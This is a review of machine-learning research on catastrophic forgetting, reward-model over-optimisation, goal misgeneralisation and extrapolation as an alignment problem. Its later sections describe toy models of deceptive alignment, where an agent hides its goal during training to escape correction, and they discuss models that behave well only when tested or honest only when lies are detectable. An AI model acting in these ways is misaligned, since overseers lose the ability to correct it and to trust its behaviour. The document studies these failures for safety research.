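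Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* by examining the network's internal workings. One of their tasks was to count how often a letter appears in a string. They fine-tuned the network to count a different letter, using strings in which the two counts always differed by the same number, so the network could keep its old count and add a constant.

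Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a "wrapper". Removing a few weights or neurons often brought the old behaviour back, and a linear readout of the internal activity could still recover the old answers. A little training on the old data also revived the ability quickly. Their result depended on the old ability being useful for the new task. It would be useful for a capped polynomial, since a network has to estimate p(x) to know whether it exceeds 0.5. Jain and colleagues regard the work of Kotha and colleagues as further support for their view.

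A network that relearns a task quickly may have retained it or may be learning it afresh. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, avoided this ambiguity by using facts about invented people. They trained a model on 100,000 biographies and taught it to answer questions about them, then fine-tuned it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

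The researchers then retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The first half didn't include the birthdays of people in the second, so correct answers had to come from facts the model still stored. Even after all the fine-tuning, when the model scored about 20% on direct testing, this retraining brought its accuracy back to about 96%.

Their safety experiment is less conclusive. Ten training examples lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of refusing harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals raised it to about 99%. Refusing is simple enough that a model might learn it from ten examples whether or not it had kept the old training.

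*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports that a transformer partly recovered forgotten facts without any retraining on old data. The transformer first learned facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, with the answers for each group drawn from a separate list. It was then fine-tuned on new people whose facts used answers from B's list. Recall of A's facts collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined.

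The collapse came from a shift in internal activity, shared by all the old facts, that favoured answers from B's list. Subtracting this shift removed the collapse but left the slow decline, which came from changes specific to each fact. Fine-tuning had therefore quickly hidden A's facts while it was still slowly erasing them.

When OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, was fine-tuned on facts about real products, its recall of older facts declined and never recovered during training. Removing the largest direction from each weight update restored most of those facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did not. A fact can therefore remain in the model without being recalled, even as fine-tuning continues.

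### When suppression turns into erasure

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long a suppressed ability lasts. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in several ways, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of those expansions, such as three out of six.

The transformers soon stopped producing the deleted expansions, but they could still interpret them in a prompt. Replacing a permitted expansion with a deleted one that had the same meaning hardly changed the transformers' internal activity. Their ability to interpret deleted expansions deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

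The two changes depended differently on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each step. After t steps, a steady push moves the weights a distance proportional to ηt, while random fluctuations move them by about η√t. Suppression took time proportional to 1/η, as expected from a steady push. Erasure of the internal representations took time proportional to 1/η², as expected from accumulated noise. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression would take ten times as long and erasure a hundred times as long.

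Luo and colleagues found a similar sequence in a transformer trained on English and French, then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French within the first 100 steps. It could relearn French immediately until about that point, but much more slowly afterwards. They suggest that Kotha and colleagues' models were in the intermediate phase, with the behaviour suppressed but the representations mostly intact.

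Penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented the later loss but did not change the early suppression. This fits the spillover experiments, where the same kind of penalty did not prevent changes elsewhere.

An ability can also disappear without a long period of drift. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, studied a simplified transformer with one linear attention layer that learned linear functions from examples. They fine-tuned it to predict one particular function, θ₀ · x, from a prompt with no examples. With five inputs, noise of variance 0.1 and a target of variance 1, their formulas give these squared errors on that function:

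| Training | No examples | Unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| All weights fine-tuned | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Value matrix only | 0.32 | 0.11 |

The value matrix determines what information attention passes on, and the other weights determine how much each item in the prompt contributes. Fine-tuning only the value matrix leaves one weight undetermined. The last row sets that weight to whatever works best on average over all linear functions when examples are unlimited.

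After full fine-tuning, unlimited examples leave the error at 1.10, the same as always predicting zero. The reason is visible in the solution. The fine-tuned network's prediction is

(θ₀ · x₁ + … + θ₀ · xₙ + θ₀ · x)/(n + 1) + (y₁ + … + yₙ)/(w(n + 1)),

where x is the new input and w is a positive constant. With no examples this equals θ₀ · x, as intended. With many examples, both averages approach zero. The network no longer combines each input with its own output, so it cannot work out a slope from the prompt. Rescaling the examples cannot restore that step, because nothing in the network carries it out any more.

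Lee and colleagues trained small networks whose errors matched these formulas. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuning all the attention weights to answer humanities questions without examples also lowered accuracy with examples. Training only the value matrix largely avoided this. The test does not show whether the language model had lost the ability to learn from examples or merely stopped using it.

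The one-layer network may have lacked the capacity for both solutions. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) concludes, mostly from models with at most 46 million weights, that learning without forgetting requires enough capacity. A larger network could add a wrapper around its original method, while a very small one has to overwrite the method itself.

### Telling a changed function from a changed guess

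Suppose that a network gives probability P to the capped function and 1 − P to the uncapped one. To minimise squared error, it should predict the average

P · min(p(x), 0.5) + (1 − P) · p(x).

If p(x) = 2 and the network predicts 1.25, it might assign equal probability to the two functions, or it might have learned a single new function with a softer cap. One output isn't enough to tell which, so a test has to vary the evidence about which function is wanted while keeping the required calculation the same.

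Wilcoxson and colleagues tested how much changing the inferred function can achieve. They used *soft prompting*, which trains extra vectors placed before the prompt and leaves the network's weights fixed, on polynomials of degree five, varying how many of the six coefficients were fixed at 1. It worked best with five fixed coefficients, when all the functions differ only by a multiple of T₅ and so pass through the same five points. The extra vectors can then act as ready-made examples. With no fixed coefficients, 50 pairs of extra vectors gave worse predictions than no fine-tuning.

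Other tests intervene inside the network or retrain it, and each measures something slightly different:

- **Restoring internal features.** *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests 12 methods for making image classifiers forget a class by restoring the features of that class in a middle layer. If the classifier recognises the class again, the later layers can still use those features, but the earlier layers may no longer produce them well enough on their own.
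- **Restoring an offset.** In the small ReLU networks of *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a useful signal could survive below the threshold at which a unit switches on. Restoring one offset to its old value partly exposed it. This requires a saved copy of the original network, and the paper does not claim that language models forget in the same way.
- **Relearning.** *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) finds that only retraining reliably restores what language models have been made to forget. Retraining on the forgotten data works fastest, but it can also teach the material again, which is why Zheng and colleagues tested on facts they had left out.

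For the capped polynomials, a test could begin with prompts whose examples all have values below 0.5. Capped and uncapped functions produce identical prompts in this case, so the network's prediction where the polynomial exceeds 0.5 shows whether it applies the cap by default. The next step would be to add uncapped examples with values above 0.5 and compare the fine-tuned network with the original on the same prompts, because the extra examples also help the original estimate the polynomial. If fine-tuning changed only the default, the two networks' errors should become equal once the prompt contains enough evidence against the cap. A remaining gap would suggest that fine-tuning damaged the network's ability to calculate the polynomial, or created a bias toward the cap that no prompt can override.

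A linear readout could distinguish those two possibilities. It would estimate p(x) from the network's internal activity at points where the output is 0.5 but the polynomial's value might be 0.8 or 2. If it worked on polynomials that weren't used to fit it, that would suggest the network still calculates the uncapped value. The same readout should fail on an untrained network. Otherwise, it might be estimating the polynomial directly from the prompt's examples, which the internal activity also carries.

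## Learned goals and rewards outside their training range

When a network learns to predict reward, another system often searches for the action with the highest predicted reward. If the search can include actions outside the training range, it tends to select ones whose predicted reward is too high.

Suppose the true reward for an action x is x(4 − x), and a ReLU network has learned it from examples between 0 and 1. At x = 1 the reward is 3 and its slope is 2. If the network continues along the tangent, it predicts 1 + 2x for x above 1. A system that maximizes the predicted reward over all x up to 6 will choose x = 6, where the prediction is 13 but the true reward is −12. The true reward peaks at 4, when x = 2.

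Beyond the training range, the prediction is too high by (x − 1)². This error averages 8.3 over inputs spread evenly between 1 and 6, but the search picks x = 6, where the error is largest, at 25. The table shows what happens as the upper limit on x rises.

| Upper limit on x | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 |
| 6 | 13 | −12 |

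A little freedom helps and more does harm, but the predicted reward rises throughout, so it gives no warning.

The system would be safer if the network fell back on its mean training label outside the range, as many image and text networks tend to do. The network would then predict about 1.67 there, so the system would stay near x = 1 and receive about 3. It would miss the best action but avoid the large loss.

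### Over-optimising a reward model

Developers of language models often train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of answers, then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this adjustment affects the true reward. Because human judgements were too expensive, they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion weights as the true, or "gold", reward. They then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on that model's choices between pairs of answers.

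They optimised against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

To measure the amount of optimisation, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence between the optimised and original distributions of answers. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold reward closely followed

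d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 4 and β = 1 it has the same shape as the true reward in the example above, although d measures a change in the distribution of answers instead of a single action.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. However, this increased d only from about 2.4 to 3.2.

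Some of the lost reward comes from selecting for noise rather than from extrapolation. If the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, choosing high scores also selects for high noise. When the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any increase in the proxy score is, on average, a real improvement. But the gold reward would still rise with the proxy score, so this effect cannot explain the fall in gold reward.

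Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers are always better in those data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even after the extra length stops helping. They did not test this explanation directly, and they acknowledge that a different kind of noise might also produce a fall.

Larger reward models had a smaller β for the gold reward, so over-optimisation did less harm. Penalising the KL divergence worked much like stopping training early and did not increase the gold reward reached at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings.

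Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on preferences, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these results. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

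More preference data helps, but the gains grow slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each new prompt. The highest gain in gold reward grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This quantity rises by only 40% as M increases from 600 to 300,000.

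For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M. The fit for log M was almost as good (0.990), but √(log M) fitted better for the larger proxies.

Aouad and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the gain,

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit suggests that K should grow roughly as log M, so doubling the permitted divergence takes about the square of the number of comparisons.

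The theory assumes that each answer's reward is independent of the others, so comparisons provide no information about answers they do not include. It therefore leaves out the faulty extrapolation that Gao and colleagues blame for the fall. In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues used the gold reward to find the best amount of optimisation, which a developer without a gold model could not do.

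Two remedies from earlier work can reduce over-optimisation: combining several reward models, and lowering predicted rewards to allow for uncertainty. But agreement between models can be misleading. If several ReLU networks all learn x(4 − x) between 0 and 1 and continue along its tangent at x = 1, they will all predict a reward of 13 at x = 6, where the true value is −12.

### Goal misgeneralisation

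A system can also acquire a goal without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, and training makes it more likely to take actions that lead to reward. In a new environment, the agent may act incompetently, or it may competently pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) called the second failure *goal misgeneralisation* and gave the first experimental demonstrations of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

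Their best-known experiment uses the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. The agent sees only the pixels. The training levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent with the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

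At least three goals fit the training levels: reaching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right. To tell the last two apart, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, and kept moving right.

The agent also had a critic, which estimates future reward from the current screen. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The two parts of the system had therefore learned different objectives from the same reward.

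Counting collected coins can hide the problem, because an agent running to the right may hit some by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with standard training got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The agent with standard training might have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding hazards.

Goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Small changes helped less in a maze where the agent had to find cheese in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

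Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the definition beyond reinforcement learning. A system meets their definition if it could perform the intended task in the new situation but behaves in a way that fits a different goal. The system need not represent that goal internally.

One example is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. Its prompt contained ten dialogues about evaluating expressions with two unknown variables, such as j + o − 6, and all ten fit the rule "ask a question first." When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" before giving the answer.

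In another example, Shah and colleagues trained an agent that earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could collect shields for protection. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, did not have this problem.

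### Preventing and predicting the wrong goal

Ordinary training may not correct a wrong goal if the situations that expose it are rare. Suppose that the total reward on each level is between 0 and 1, and that pursuing a wrong goal reduces the reward on only 1% of the training levels. This lowers the average reward by at most 0.01, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best average may still produce an agent with the wrong goal. If every later level is of the rare kind, the agent could get no reward at all.

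In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) propose concentrating training on the levels where the agent has the most *regret*, the difference between the best achievable reward and its own. For example, if an agent always heads for the corner where the cheese usually is, an adversary moves the cheese elsewhere. They prove that if the agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average reward is within ε of the best possible for any mix of the available levels.

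In the grid-world experiments, current regret-based methods were more robust than training on random levels but still failed in some cases. The proof assumes that the designer can generate the revealing levels and has a reliable reward for them. In the opening example, the adversary would choose x = 6, and someone would have to supply the true reward of −12. The method therefore finds useful places to extend the training range, but it does not specify how the agent should act beyond the available levels.

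*CoinRun* tested ACE, a method that continued to learn from the test levels without receiving rewards there. In one situation, the ACE agent went back for the coin while the standard agent remained stuck. ACE does need access to the test levels.

Another approach is to predict an agent's goals from its training history. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. Brown and Young tested the agents by offering them each of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects.

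The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although they had never had to choose between two rewarded objects in training. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a score to every object and used the scores to predict choices left out of the fit. They correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often for 89.73% of pairs.

Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour, and preferences from the first stage persisted through the second. Colour had mattered more in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where an agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature an agent follows can therefore depend on the details of the experiment.

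Brown and Young's predictive model assigns a value to each colour and shape, and training raises the total for the goal object to a fixed level. If that level is 1 and shapes gain value four times as fast as colours, training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 0.8 and "red" 0.2. A black cross then already has a total of 0.8, so training on it next adds only 0.2, of which "black" gets 0.04. If the agent had trained on the black cross first, "black" would have received 0.2. The values learned from the earlier goal persist and limit what the agent learns from the later one.

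Training on one object changes another's value in proportion to their similarity, the same rule given earlier for spillover in a model with fixed features. Brown and Young extended the dataset to 298 agents by adding distracting objects to some of the training mazes. Their model used the same 57 settings for every agent and predicted the choices of two-stage agents even when fitted only to single-stage ones. But a version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well. The experiments also covered only one network design and one kind of task, with a single run for each training history.

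### Two toy models of a hidden goal

In *deceptive alignment*, a system behaves as intended during training because it expects that training would otherwise change its goal. Two small experiments posted on online forums explore this possibility.

In the first, an agent starts at (0, 0) on a grid. The true loss is the agent's squared distance from the line y = x, minus its height y, so the agent should climb while staying near the line. Training covers heights up to 5, and from y = 6 the agent counts as beyond human control. The agent plans up to 12 steps ahead using a learned model of the loss. The author gave the agent accurate knowledge of where control ends and how training changes it.

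Far from the training region, the learned loss was very different from the true one. The agent stayed close to the line until it reached the end of human control, then moved away from it. The author later found a bug that let the agent alter its loss model during planning, making its existing behaviour look better. After the fix, 20 random seeds gave these results:

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Clearly misaligned, or did not climb far | 7 |
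| Deceptively aligned | 2 |
| Mostly aligned | 6 |
| Fully aligned | 5 |

Two runs out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 32%. The toy experiment shows that a planner can act on a learned loss that is wrong outside the training range. The author supplied the knowledge the planner needed for deception, so the experiment does not show that training would produce a planner with that knowledge.

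The second toy model has no neural network. In each of 100 episodes, an agent outputs a number y. Training penalises y², so the intended output is zero, but the agent's own goal is to match its outputs to its parameter θ, which starts at 0.8. Gradient descent can change θ only during the first 20 episodes. The author found the agent's best plan by backward induction, solving the last episode first and working back to the start.

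In the first episode, the best output was only 3% of θ. The agent benefits from hiding its goal. Outputting zero throughout training gives it a penalty of about 20 × 0.8² = 12.8. If training instead reduced θ to zero, the penalty over the other 80 episodes would be 80 × 0.8² = 51.2, measured against the original goal.

When training continued for all 100 episodes, the agent still began with an output of only 5% of θ, so it hid its goal even without a later period to pursue it freely. Hiding slowed the change in θ but did not prevent it, and θ ended at 0.08.

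This toy example assumes that the agent has an unwanted goal and understands how training will affect it. It shows only that such an agent can have a reason to hide its goal. The CoinRun result does not require such planning, because moving right and seeking the coin produced the same behaviour throughout training.

### Is alignment an extrapolation problem?

According to another forum post, alignment is partly a problem of fitting functions. Training data do not determine a function's values elsewhere, so trusting a system in new situations requires an assumption from outside the data. For example, we can extend a straight line through measurements of a spring because, by Hooke's law, the extension is proportional to the force up to the spring's elastic limit. On this view, part of the alignment problem is that we do not know whether the corresponding assumption holds for an AI system.

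CoinRun fits this description well. The reward was correct and the agent performed well in training, but in every training level the coin was at the end, so the agent earned the same reward whether it pursued the coin or the end of the level.

However, the argument also applies to gaps between training examples, as its author accepts. Networks often predict well in those gaps, so we cannot infer how likely failure is from the lack of a logical guarantee. The likelihood depends on the network, the data and the task.

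The post also represents every possible image as a single whole number, so that an image classifier resembles a curve on a graph. With such a numbering, changing one pixel can move an image far along the axis, and very different images can be neighbours. An image's position between two training examples is therefore weak evidence that it resembles the training data.

The author doubts that, without a further assumption, good behaviour in training makes good behaviour elsewhere more likely. A prior can provide that assumption. Suppose that half of the candidate systems have the intended goal, a quarter have a wrong goal that looks the same in training, and a quarter have a wrong goal that training exposes. Good behaviour in training rules out the last group and raises the probability of the intended goal from 1/2 to 2/3. More tests of the same kind would leave it at 2/3, because the two remaining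 groups behave identically in them.

Some alignment failures do not involve extrapolation. Gao and colleagues point out that human labellers may choose answers that only appear to match what they want. A reward model that reproduced those choices perfectly would be wrong even inside its training range.

### Broadening the training range

An obvious remedy is to train on more varied situations. In the opening example, data up to x = 2.5 would be enough. The true reward is falling there with a slope of −1, so a straight continuation would fall too, and the system would choose x = 2. Results in the CoinRun and monster experiments also improved when training included situations that separated the intended goal from the alternative.

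One proposal applies this idea to language models by training them, in many different settings, on decisions such as whether to evade human control, how to use power and how to reason about their own goals. Varying only the settings would not be enough. Similarly, photographs of forks in different lighting teach a network to ignore lighting, but it also needs examples with unusual numbers of prongs to learn what counts as a fork.

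A critic of the proposal objects that text has no obvious training range, because conversations, unlike numbers, have no natural order that places one between two others. Measuring how surprising a text is to the model does not solve this, because it largely restates that the text is unfamiliar. Covering more of the space could also require far more data. Extending the range by 10% in each of 100 independent directions, at the same density of examples, would take about 14,000 times as much.

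The proposal's author replies that the relevant directions are probably abstract features, such as honesty or following instructions, but admits that nobody knows how to map them. Distance in a model's internal activity partly predicted where emergent misalignment would appear. This is some evidence that useful coordinates of this kind exist, but it does not yet give a reliable boundary.

Training on artificial scenarios might also teach a model to behave well only when it recognises a test. Such a model could pass every artificial scenario, however varied, and behave differently in use. Participants in the forum discussion suggest, on informal evidence, that similar training made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more aware of being tested.

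Training a model to be honest raises a similar problem. If someone could check every statement in the training examples, the examples fit both a model that is always honest and one that is honest only when a lie might be discovered. To distinguish the two, developers need examples where the model has reason to think a lie would go unnoticed, but where the developers know the truth and can correct the model.
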